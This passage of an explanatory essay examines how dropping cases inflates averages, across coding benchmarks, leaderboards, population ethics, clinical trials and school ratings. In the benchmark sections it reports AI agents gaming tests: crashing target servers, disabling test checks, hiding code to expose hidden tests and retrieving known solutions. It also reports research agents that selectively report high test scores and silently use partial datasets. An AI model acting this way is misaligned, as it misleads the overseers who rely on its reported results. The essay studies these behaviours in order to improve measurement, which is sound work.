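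The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Deleting the 82 would raise the score of a model that had solved 400 of the 500 tasks, but none of those, from 80% to 96% (400 of 418). The deletion would be justified, since a model shouldn't fail for not guessing the name of a function. But auditing the tasks that models fail mostly uncovers faults that lower scores. Tasks with tests so weak that wrong solutions pass are more likely to be among those that models solve.

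Choosing tasks by one model's failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and whether one solves a task is unrelated to whether the other does. On a benchmark made of the 40 tasks the first model failed, it would score 0% and the second would score 60%. If the first model failed some of those tasks through bad luck, its score would rise on a second attempt, which would look like progress. Running each task 64 times, as OpenAI did, mostly removes the effect of luck but not the bias against the model used to choose the tasks.

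### Checking the passes

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited successful runs instead. For each run, an AI agent compared the submitted code with the task description and wrote tests for requirements the code might violate. A test counted against the code only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent then threw out tests that demanded more than the description did. The table shows the three benchmarks with the most runs.

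| Benchmark | Runs | Original pass rate | Pass rate after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 8,862 | 50.6% | 33.2% |

Across all five benchmarks, the audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passes, or 34.4%. Yao and colleagues counted these runs as failures and kept them in the total. If they had dropped the rejected runs, the overall pass rate would have been 2,942 of 7,317, or 40.2%. DeepSWE supplied 70% of the runs, so the overall figures mostly reflect that benchmark. SWE-Marathon contributed only two tasks, because the researchers left out any that needed graphics processors or took extremely long. Leaving out the very long tasks probably made the remaining ones easier than the full benchmark.

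This audit can only turn passes into failures. Correct solutions that overly strict tests rejected still count as wrong, which lowers the corrected rates, while any faults the agents missed raise them. The verdicts also depend on an AI's judgement of what a task description requires. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version that reused tests across runs of the same task. The full audit had rejected only about half of the runs that this version rejected. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions.

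OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

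Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which would help explain this. Models may also have looked up the answers. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which an AI judge examined Claude Opus 4.8 Max's runs on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Deleting only the tasks that unfairly fail models would leave these passes in place, and they would count for more in the score.

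The set of benchmarks can change too. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026. When an index combines several benchmarks into one number, dropping one can change a model's rank even if nobody reruns any tests.

### Runs that crash, time out or end in a refusal

An evaluator also has to decide what to do with runs that don't produce a normal answer. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds in 60, fails in 20, reaches a time limit in 10 and refuses the task in 5. In the other 5, the evaluator's server crashes.

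| Runs left out | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Server crashes | 60 of 95, or 63% |
| Server crashes and refusals | 60 of 90, or 67% |
| Server crashes, refusals and timeouts | 60 of 80, or 75% |

Repeating runs that crashed is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the crash. Leaving out runs that timed out is harder to defend, because long and difficult tasks probably time out more often.

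How a test should count refusals depends on its purpose. For a user who wanted working code, a refusal is a failure. But when a tester wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, counting refusals as failures can make the model look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found both refusals and faulty tools when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests, so testers do have to decide how to count such cases.

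### What to do with runs that cheat

Cheating runs are a harder case because they look like successes. Hamin and Edelman searched for them in past test runs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They define cheating by its effect on the measurement, so a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular security flaw, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by cheating, because the agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded by cheating, and in some of these the agents disabled checks in the tests.

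CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators can discard cheating runs if they are rare, but might automatically mark them as failures if they are common. This distinction makes sense because discarding cheating runs, rather than failing them, raises the pass rate more when they are common. Suppose 50 of 100 runs pass. If one of those passes is a cheat, the pass rate is 49% if it is marked as a failure and 49.5% if it is discarded. If 30 of the passes are cheats, the two rates are 20% and 29%.

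Discarding runs in which a model cheated can also reward cheating. Suppose two models can each solve the same 50 of 100 tasks. One tries the other 50 honestly, fails them all and scores 50%. The other cheats on 30 of them and fails the remaining 20, and the evaluator catches and discards every case of cheating. The second model then scores 50 of 70, or 71%, which is 21 points higher even though it solved no more tasks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, warns in *Background* that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions. Discarding the runs that exploit a loophole reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it.

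METR (2026) had to make this choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

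| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a long time horizon. The resulting interval ranges from less than two working days to more than five working years.

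Dropping these runs would be fair if the model, working honestly, would have done as well on them as on its other runs at tasks of similar length. That is doubtful, because models may cheat more on tasks they find hard. Rogero cites a benchmark on which some models cheated on harder versions of tasks but not on the standard ones. Counting every cheat as a failure may instead underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. If METR caught all the cheating, 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate of what the model could do honestly, but we can't tell from the data how cautious. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

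### The best of 27 variants

A leaderboard can leave out whole models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model at once and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

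Even if every variant is equally good, the best measured score will tend to be higher than their true score. Write a and b for the measured scores of two equal variants. The higher one is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term equals the true score on average. The second is half the gap between the two scores, which is never negative and is positive whenever they differ. The best of two therefore beats the true score on average unless the measurement is perfect. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected excess for N variants is σ times a number that grows slowly with N:

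| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | With σ = 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

Singh and colleagues' experiment implies a σ of roughly 11. They submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where most of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

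LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many scores is taking advantage of noise.

LMArena had a stronger case when it disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain, and LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

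LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because if each vote is a win or loss against an equally strong opponent, 3,000 votes leave a random error of about 6 points, and the formula gives an excess of about 14 points for 50 variants. The excess shrinks as new votes arrive, and should roughly halve after another 3,000. Luck alone therefore gives a modest and temporary advantage, though it can be enough to pass a close rival.

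When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good, and users do benefit if the better variant is released. But if one company tests 27 variants and another tests one, the leaderboard compares the best of 27 with a single attempt. LMArena said any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard that LMArena runs.

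If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, required companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested was identical to the one they would release. It also removed any model that was not public within two weeks of receiving its score. These rules tie each score to a model that people can use. Readers still can't judge how much of a score might be luck without knowing how many variants the company tried.

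Singh and colleagues also found that, without any announcement, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests. Of these, 64% were open models. The official list of retired models had only 47. Retirement can make rankings less reliable, because a retired model's score comes from older requests and opponents, but it doesn't raise an average here.

### Research agents that choose what to report

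An AI system that carries out research can make all these choices itself. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. The systems had to find a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

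Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would choose benchmarks that made their results look good. They asked the systems to pick four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, giving the datasets meaningless names and showing only the best previous score on each. The systems tended to choose either datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list. Easier datasets had higher previous scores, so choosing by score favours easy tests. But the systems did not seek out datasets on which their own methods did well, as a researcher trying to inflate a result would.

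Both systems sometimes used only part of a dataset, or created a new one, without mentioning it in the paper. A reader would then mistake a score on part of the dataset for a score on all of it. Neither system used the test data while training its models.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both could see the test results when they ranked their experiments, and they favoured those with high test scores even when training or validation results were weak. This is the best-of-N problem again. Suppose ten methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system measures each on 1,000 test questions. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72% on average. The gain is smaller if all ten are tested on the same questions, because their errors will partly coincide.

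The two systems' selective reporting doesn't seem to be deliberate deception, and newer systems may behave differently. The practice is still hard to detect from a finished paper, because a paper that presents the best of ten experiments can look the same as one that presents the only experiment. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether a piece of research contained such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the system's logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals require the logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own.

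## Average welfare and the removal of the badly off

A hospital's death rate matters because people use it to judge the surgeons. If the rate falls because the hospital turned sick patients away, a critic can object that the surgeons are no better than before. That objection doesn't work against average utilitarianism, an ethical theory in which average welfare is itself the goal.

Average utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the highest average welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Under its main alternative, total utilitarianism, the best outcome has the highest total welfare. The two theories always rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, but they can rank them differently when a choice changes that number.

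Suppose nine people have a welfare of 8 and one has a welfare of 2. The average is 7.4 and the total is 74. If the tenth person dies painlessly and nobody else gains or loses, the average rises to 8 while the total falls to 72. Average utilitarianism therefore seems to count the death as an improvement, although the person had a life worth living. As long as welfare is unequal, somebody is below the average, and the same reasoning applies to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, on this view, the world would be better if "all but the most ecstatic were killed".

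A death can raise the average even if the person who dies isn't badly off in any ordinary sense. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900, on a scale where the happiest people today reach 10. The average would still rise if that one person died.

### Counting whole lives

The best reply is that this objection wrongly averages over only the people alive at a given moment, so anyone who dies drops out of the average. If the theory instead averages lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives, killing someone lowers that person's lifetime welfare without changing the number of lives counted. Medical researchers follow a similar rule when they include every enrolled patient in a trial's results.

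To compare the two methods, suppose the ten people's scores are yearly, and all ten are 40 and would otherwise live to 80.

| | Tenth person lives to 80 | Tenth person dies at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year from now on | 7.4 | 8 |
| Sum of the yearly averages over 80 years | 592 | 616 |
| Average per whole life | 592 | 584 |

Hurka pointed out that whether the death counts as an improvement depends on the order of the calculation. The death raises the result if we average across people each year and then add up the years. If we instead add up each person's years and then average across people, the death lowers the result, because the tenth person loses 80 units and still counts as one of ten.

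The reply doesn't hold when someone's remaining years would be worse than nothing, because an earlier death would then raise the whole-life average. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds this intuitive but adds that it doesn't mean anyone should bring the death about. Total utilitarianism has the same implication. Both theories could also favour killing one person if others gained enough from it, so that problem doesn't come from averaging.

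The reply also depends on adding up welfare over the years of a life, rather than averaging it. Suppose someone has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and can expect 900 a year from now on. Living longer would lower their yearly average, so an early death counts as better on a theory that averages the years. Leaving out the worse years keeps that average higher, just as removing badly off people raises the average of a group.

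With these details settled, the whole-lives version answers the removal objection, because it gives no credit for taking an existing person out of the count.

### Who gets born

Births still change which lives are averaged. If the ten people's lives average 592 units, a child whose life would contain 500 lowers the average and so, on the whole-lives theory, makes the outcome worse, even if the child would be happy and nobody else would lose anything. In Hurka's extreme example, past lives contained 100,000 units each, and a change in the climate means that future lives will contain only 90,000. The theory then implies that people should stop having children and let humanity die out, even though the best lives today contain only 1,000 units on the same scale.

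Parfit's best-known objection to the average view is that the value of having a child would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since their lives count in the average too. He thought it obvious that research in Egyptology could not bear on whether to have a child. Excluding the dead from the average avoids this, but the value of having a child then depends on how well people will live in the distant future.

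It also leaves unresolved another of his cases, in which a disease makes nearly everyone sterile and there is only enough antidote for France. The French would have been the best-off nation anyway, and they become slightly worse off because they lose foreign art and technology. But average future welfare is higher because billions of slightly less fortunate people are never born. Nobody is killed, and hardly anyone who lives gains, so the rise is almost entirely a composition effect.

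Creating miserable lives can also raise an average. Suppose 98 people have a welfare of −10 and the two tyrants who torment them have a welfare of 10, for an average of −9.6. If the tyrants torment any new children slightly less, leaving each with a welfare of −9, each birth raises the average. Parfit uses a case like this to argue that the average theory is absurd, since the children's lives would be much worse than nothing.

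A related problem arises even when most people are doing well. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gave the name "sadistic conclusion" to the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, when neither addition affects anyone else. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, give an example that starts with ten people at 10:

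| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 100 | 10 |
| One person added at −1 | 99 | 9 |
| Two people added at 1 | 102 | 8.5 |

On the average view, adding one slightly bad life to a population is better than adding two slightly good ones if the existing average is high enough, because the two good lives lower the average more.

*Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, calls the conclusion "practically void of content". This view has some merit. If a theory implies that adding a mediocre life makes things worse, it is hardly surprising that adding enough of them is worse than adding one slightly miserable life, which the theory still counts as a loss. But the tyrants' case is harder to dismiss, because the average view counts the miserable lives in that case as a gain.

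### The price of using totals

Total utilitarianism avoids all of these results. A life adds to the total if it is worth living and subtracts from it otherwise, however well the ancient Egyptians lived. But enough additional people can then make up for any loss in quality of life. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, so two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, would be a better outcome. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and compared it to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

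The conclusion of Parfit's argument is hard to avoid, even for someone who has never accepted total utilitarianism. The argument compares three outcomes, and the numbers used here are invented. The two groups live on different continents and don't know about each other.

| Outcome | First group | Second group | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | Nobody | 10 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10 | 10 people at 5 | 7.5 | 150 |
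| B | 10 people at 8 | 10 people at 8 | 8 | 160 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds people with good lives who harm nobody. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and the second group gains more than the first group loses. So B should be better than A. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

On the average view, the argument fails at its first step, because adding the second group lowers the average from 10 to 7.5. The view therefore implies that the second group's existence makes things worse, which Parfit thought implausible.

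Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Grill cites Torbjörn Tännsjö's suggestion that most of us may already have lives barely worth living, in which case the huge population would live much as we do.

Maximizing total welfare can favour killing an existing person when maximizing average welfare would not. Suppose the world has room for only ten people at a time, and someone could kill the tenth person at age 40 to make room for a newcomer whose whole life would contain 640 units. The total over all lives would rise from 5,920 to 6,480. The whole-lives average would fall from 592 to about 589, because the victim's shortened life would still be counted alongside the newcomer's. The average would rise only if the newcomer's life contained more than 672 units.

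### Critical levels and person-affecting views

Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, keeps the sum but subtracts a fixed amount k for each person:

value = (u₁ − k) + (u₂ − k) + … + (uₙ − k)

Here uᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare. Adding a life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above k. If k is 3, the two trillion people with welfare 1 together count for minus four trillion, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion.

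Arrhenius shows that the theory implies the sadistic conclusion instead. With k at 3, adding ten people at 2 changes the value by −10, while adding one person at −1 changes it by −4, so the theory ranks adding the one person higher, even though that person's life is worse than nothing. It also ranks adding a hundred people in torment at −97, which changes the value by −10,000, above adding 10,001 people with mildly good lives at 2, which changes it by −10,001.

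The level is also hard to set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that a low level allows outcomes nearly as repugnant as the original, while a high one counts clearly good lives as losses.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson, who defended such a view, distinguished making people happy from making happy people, and held that only the first is good for people. Person-affecting views deal with the removal objection because killing the tenth person is bad for that person. They also explain why a couple who decide not to have a happy child have wronged nobody.

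The main difficulty is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman is ill, and a child she conceives now will have a permanent disability but a life worth living. If she waits a few months, she will recover and have a healthy child, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Conceiving now is worse for nobody, because the child with the disability would otherwise never have existed. Yet most people think she should wait, and both the average and the total view can explain why.

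A utilitarian theory can keep the concern for actual people by counting only those who come to exist. Whose interests count then depends partly on the choice being made. Gustafsson (2024) argues that such theories can prescribe a choice that is worse for everyone whose interests matter.

Compromises between average and total welfare can also lead to the sadistic conclusion. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population increases. This behaves like a total when there are few people and like an average when there are many. Arrhenius tested a version in which each additional person adds 90% as much to the multiplier as the one before. If the population starts as one person at 100, adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, while adding two people at 1 gives about 92, so the formula ranks adding the person at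 −1 higher.

Arrhenius then proved that any theory of this type that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions: the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or a preference for some unequal populations over equal populations of the same size with higher average welfare.

### Defences of the average view

If every theory has some implication that people find hard to accept, a few such implications are not enough to rule out average utilitarianism. Pressman (2015) argues in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* that we should accept the theory, despite what he describes as a near consensus that it is absurd.

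*Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, compares a family with and without another child. It argues that the child deserves the same weight as everyone else only if it is born, because otherwise there is nobody to give weight to. The family should therefore not have the child if everyone would be better off without the birth. This is a good argument against adding up the welfare of imaginary people, but it fits a person-affecting view as well as it fits the average view. The argument covers births that leave others worse off, whereas the average view also counts against having a child with below-average welfare when the birth leaves nobody else worse off.

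Another defence uses a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. If they are certain to exist, and so to be in the group, they would want its average welfare to be high. Parfit replied that this certainty makes the choice unfair, like choosing a rule that harms women when you know you will be a man.

Parfit tests the method on two versions of the last generation in history. In one, ten people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally badly for fifty years minus a day. A self-interested chooser who was certain to exist would prefer the second, because it would spare them one day of agony. Parfit concludes that the method ignores the fact that the second version contains nearly a million times as much suffering.

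Grill offers the most developed recent defence. He points out that a large total may come from a huge number of people with poor lives, whereas a high average means that many people are living well. He thinks people care about the latter when they think of the future, since they hope that those born in 2100 will have good lives without hoping that there will be a lot of them.

His theory takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in each year, then adds up the yearly averages. How well the ancient Egyptians lived no longer affects the value of a birth today, and human extinction becomes a great loss because no later years can add to the total. But the theory brings back a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which five billion years of lives with an average welfare of 1 are as good as five million years with an average of 1,000.

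Grill chose to count each life in its year of birth to stop early deaths from raising the score. Suppose each life counted in its year of death instead. One person dies in the first year after a life worth 10, and two others die in the second year after lives worth 90 each. The yearly averages are 10 and 90, which add up to 100. If one of those two instead dies a year earlier, after a life worth 80, the averages are 45 and 90, which add up to 135. Using the year of birth prevents this, because no later event can move a person to another year.

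It doesn't prevent people from changing when somebody is born, though. Tarsney and colleagues give this example:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the first period | 21 and 31 | 30 |
| Born in the second period | 11 | 10 and 20 |
| Averages | 26 and 11 | 30 and 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

The same three people exist in both outcomes, but in B each is one unit worse off and the middle one is born later. Moving that person into the later group raises both groups' averages, as in the Will Rogers phenomenon, so Grill's theory ranks B higher even though it is worse for everyone. A single average over all lives would rank B lower, as would a total. Tarsney and colleagues consider the problem decisive, and it is hard to see how a theory that adds up group averages could avoid it as long as people can be born into different groups.

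They also doubt that grouping by birth year solves the Egyptian problem, because a mother in ancient Mexico would still have had to consider the welfare of Egyptians born at the same time, even though she could not cross the ocean to reach them.

Grill himself thinks averaging suits only future lives that are worth living, and that existing people and future lives of suffering need some other method. That would exclude the tyrants' case, and helping someone alive today would matter just as much however many other people there were. But he leaves open how to combine the methods.

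His worry about existing people becomes more serious under risk. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, show that maximizing the expected average can go against the interests of everyone a choice affects. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ann shares the world with one other person or with 99. She can accept a gamble in which she loses 2 units of welfare in the small world and gains 10 in the large one. Nobody else is affected, and her expected gain is 4 units. But her loss lowers the average in the small world by 1, while her gain raises it in the large world by only 0.1. The expected average falls by 0.45, so she should refuse the gamble under the theory.

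### Whose preferences an AI system combines

Developers who train AI systems on people's preferences face similar questions. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model on the pooled comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It cites findings that pooled feedback can give minority groups too little weight.

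In one model, each of N people has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The system's score is the weighted sum of what each person gains compared with a system that chooses at random. With equal weights, this is average welfare. The model takes the N people as given, so the system can't improve its score by changing who they are, but somebody has to decide whom to include.

Suppose a system could adopt a rule that benefits nine people by 1 unit each and harms a tenth by 12. Over all ten, the average change is −0.3 and the total is −3, so the rule is harmful by either measure. If nobody collects the tenth person's preferences, the measured average change is 1 and the total is 9, so the rule appears beneficial by both. Switching from averages to totals doesn't help, because the tenth person is missing from both.

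Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximize welfare while limiting harm to any individual or group. Such a limit could protect the tenth person, but only if the developers had an estimate of what that person, or a group they belong to, wanted.

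## Counting rules that make exclusion unprofitable

When developers don't know what a missing person wanted, no formula can recover that person's preferences. But an evaluator can decide beforehand how to count missing members, using a rule that lets nobody benefit from a member's absence.

### Keeping every patient in the analysis

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups should be alike in everything else. Dropping patients afterwards can undo this. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival, and each group has 100 patients, 20 of them so ill that they will die with or without it. The drug makes ten of the 20 in the drug group feel worse, and they stop taking it. If the researchers leave those ten out, the death rate is 10 of 90, or 11%, in the drug group and 20% in the other, so the drug appears to nearly halve deaths.

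Intention-to-treat analysis prevents this. It counts every randomised patient in the group they were assigned to, according to the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The ten who stopped still count as drug patients, and the death rate is 20% in both groups.

Intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group they were assigned to, so researchers can't remove patients, move them between groups or leave them uncounted. If the researchers also define the analysis in the trial's protocol, they can't pick a convenient set of patients after seeing the results. They can still enrol patients who are likely to do well, but this helps both groups equally, and the trial measures the difference between them. A school's pass rate has no control group, so a school can still raise it by admitting students who are likely to pass.

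Restoring excluded patients changes results. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a check of 133 cancer trials. In 69% of them, the original analysis left out between 0.3% and 38% of the patients, often more from the experimental treatment group. Reviewers put about 1,800 patients back, which made the new treatments look slightly worse in most cases. For soft-tissue sarcoma, the estimated amount by which chemotherapy reduced the risk of death fell from 15% to 10%, and the evidence for any benefit weakened.

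Some researchers use a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, which might leave out patients who never took a dose. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a study in which trials with modified analyses exaggerated benefits. The odds ratios in these trials were about 20% lower than in trials with strict intention-to-treat analyses, so a true odds ratio of 0.90 would appear as 0.72. The CONSORT guideline advises researchers to avoid the "modified" label and state exactly whom they analysed.

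The main limit of intention-to-treat is that researchers can keep a patient on the list without knowing what happened to them. Many trials lack outcomes for more than 10% of their patients. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but their assumptions may be wrong. One common method carries forward the last known value, so a patient who felt better in week two and then disappeared counts as better at the end. Researchers may also call an analysis intention-to-treat when it doesn't include every patient. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate in severe malaria* criticises a trial whose researchers used the term even though they left two groups of patients out of every analysis and assumed that eight others they had lost track of all recovered.

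The rule also counts patients who should never have been enrolled. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* discusses whether researchers may drop patients who turn out to be ineligible. If one in ten patients in a malaria trial doesn't have malaria, the drug can't help them, and counting them makes an effective drug look weaker. Leaving them out is reasonable if somebody judges every patient's eligibility from a blood sample taken before randomisation, without knowing which treatment the patient got or how they did. Rechecking the diagnosis only for patients who died on the new drug would be misleading.

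### Counting absent pupils as failures

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on American schools since 2015, has a blunter rule for pupils who aren't tested. States must divide the number of proficient pupils by 95% of all pupils or by the number tested, whichever is greater, according to the text of the law on GovInfo. If a school has 200 pupils, tests 160 and finds 120 proficient, its pass rate among those tested is 120/160, or 75%. But 95% of 200 is 190, which is more than 160, so the official rate is 120/190, or 63%.

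The 5% allowance leaves a small reward for exclusion. If all 200 pupils took the test and 120 were proficient, the rate would be 60%. Keeping away ten pupils who would have failed would raise it to 63%, but keeping an eleventh away would not raise it further, because the denominator can't fall below 190, which is 95% of 200. Below 95% participation, testing one more pupil can't lower the rate and will raise it if the pupil passes. The Texas schools that exempted special-education pupils in 1999 would have gained much less under this rule.

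The same calculation applies to each subgroup of pupils, so a school can't offset absences in one group with full attendance in another. But the rule doesn't stop schools from moving pupils elsewhere. A pupil who has attended a school for less than half the year doesn't count towards its rating, but does count in the results that the state and the district publish. This is fair to a school that takes in a pupil in March, although it also lets a school protect its rating by removing a weak pupil early enough in the year.

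States decide what else happens to a school that tests too few pupils. Under the previous law, No Child Left Behind, a school that tested fewer than 95% of its pupils automatically failed (Education Week, 2018). Critics object that schools don't control all absences, because some parents refuse the tests in protest. Education Week (2016) reported that New York's education commissioner, MaryEllen Elia, complained that the federal government had not given states enough flexibility to deal with the rule's unintended consequences. FairTest, which campaigns against heavy reliance on standardised tests, says in *Federal Law and Regulations on Opting Out Under ESSA* (2018) that extra penalties punish schools for what parents and pupils do.

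Colorado tries to meet this objection by calculating two participation rates, according to the Colorado Department of Education's *Assessment Participation and Accountability*. The total rate counts a pupil whose parents refused the test as a non-participant, while the accountability rate leaves that pupil out. Suppose a school tests 160 of its 200 pupils. Of the other 40, 32 have parents who refused the test and eight are absent. The total rate is 80%, but the accountability rate is 160/168, or 95.2%, so the state doesn't lower the school's rating. If two of the 32 had been absent without a refusal, the accountability rate would have been 94.1%. A school with that rate in two subjects would typically have its rating lowered one level.

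For its federal calculations, Colorado first identifies struggling schools from the available scores. It then repeats the analysis for the remaining schools with low total participation, giving the lowest possible score to every missing pupil beyond the 5% allowance. It labels schools identified only in this second round "Due to Participation Only", meaning that they might be struggling or might just have many absent pupils.

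Colorado's state ratings are more lenient. A school with 52% total participation can keep a good rating, with a note on the front page that participation was low. This avoids blaming the school for parents' decisions, but it also rewards a school when the parents of its weakest pupils excuse them from the test. Colorado forbids schools to impose unreasonable requirements that would encourage parents to refuse testing, but it would be hard to detect a school privately encouraging a parent to refuse.

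There is little evidence that the federal denominator itself changed test participation. According to K-12 Dive, participation in New Jersey's mathematics tests rose from 86% in 2014–15 to 95% in 2016–17. But states didn't have to start identifying schools under the new law until 2017–18, after this rise. Schools may have been preparing for the law, or the protest may have faded.

### Following pupils who leave

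A school that loses its weak pupils before the exam year can test every remaining pupil and still report an inflated score. A cohort measure prevents this by starting the count earlier. American states, for example, report an adjusted cohort graduation rate. The federal government added this measure to the No Child Left Behind rules under Education Secretary Margaret Spellings, according to Education Next's *Is the High School Graduation Rate Really Going Up?* States take the pupils who start ninth grade together, add those who transfer in and subtract those who transfer out, emigrate or die. The rate is the share of this adjusted group that earns a regular diploma within four years.

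Suppose 100 pupils start ninth grade. Ten transfer to other schools, 20 drop out and 70 graduate on time. The graduation rate excludes transfers, so it is 70/90, or 78%, no matter when the dropouts left. A pupil who repeats ninth grade also stays in the original cohort, so the Texas method of holding weak pupils back would lower this rate unless they caught up. The cohort rule stops a school from removing pupils from the count without documentation, but it gives the school a reason to record dropouts as transfers. If the school records ten of its dropouts that way, the rate becomes 70/80, or 88%.

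If a pupil drops out after less than half a year at their last school, the law also requires the district to count them at either the high school where they spent the most time or the one they attended last. Otherwise a school could send a likely dropout elsewhere in the autumn, and neither school would have to count them.

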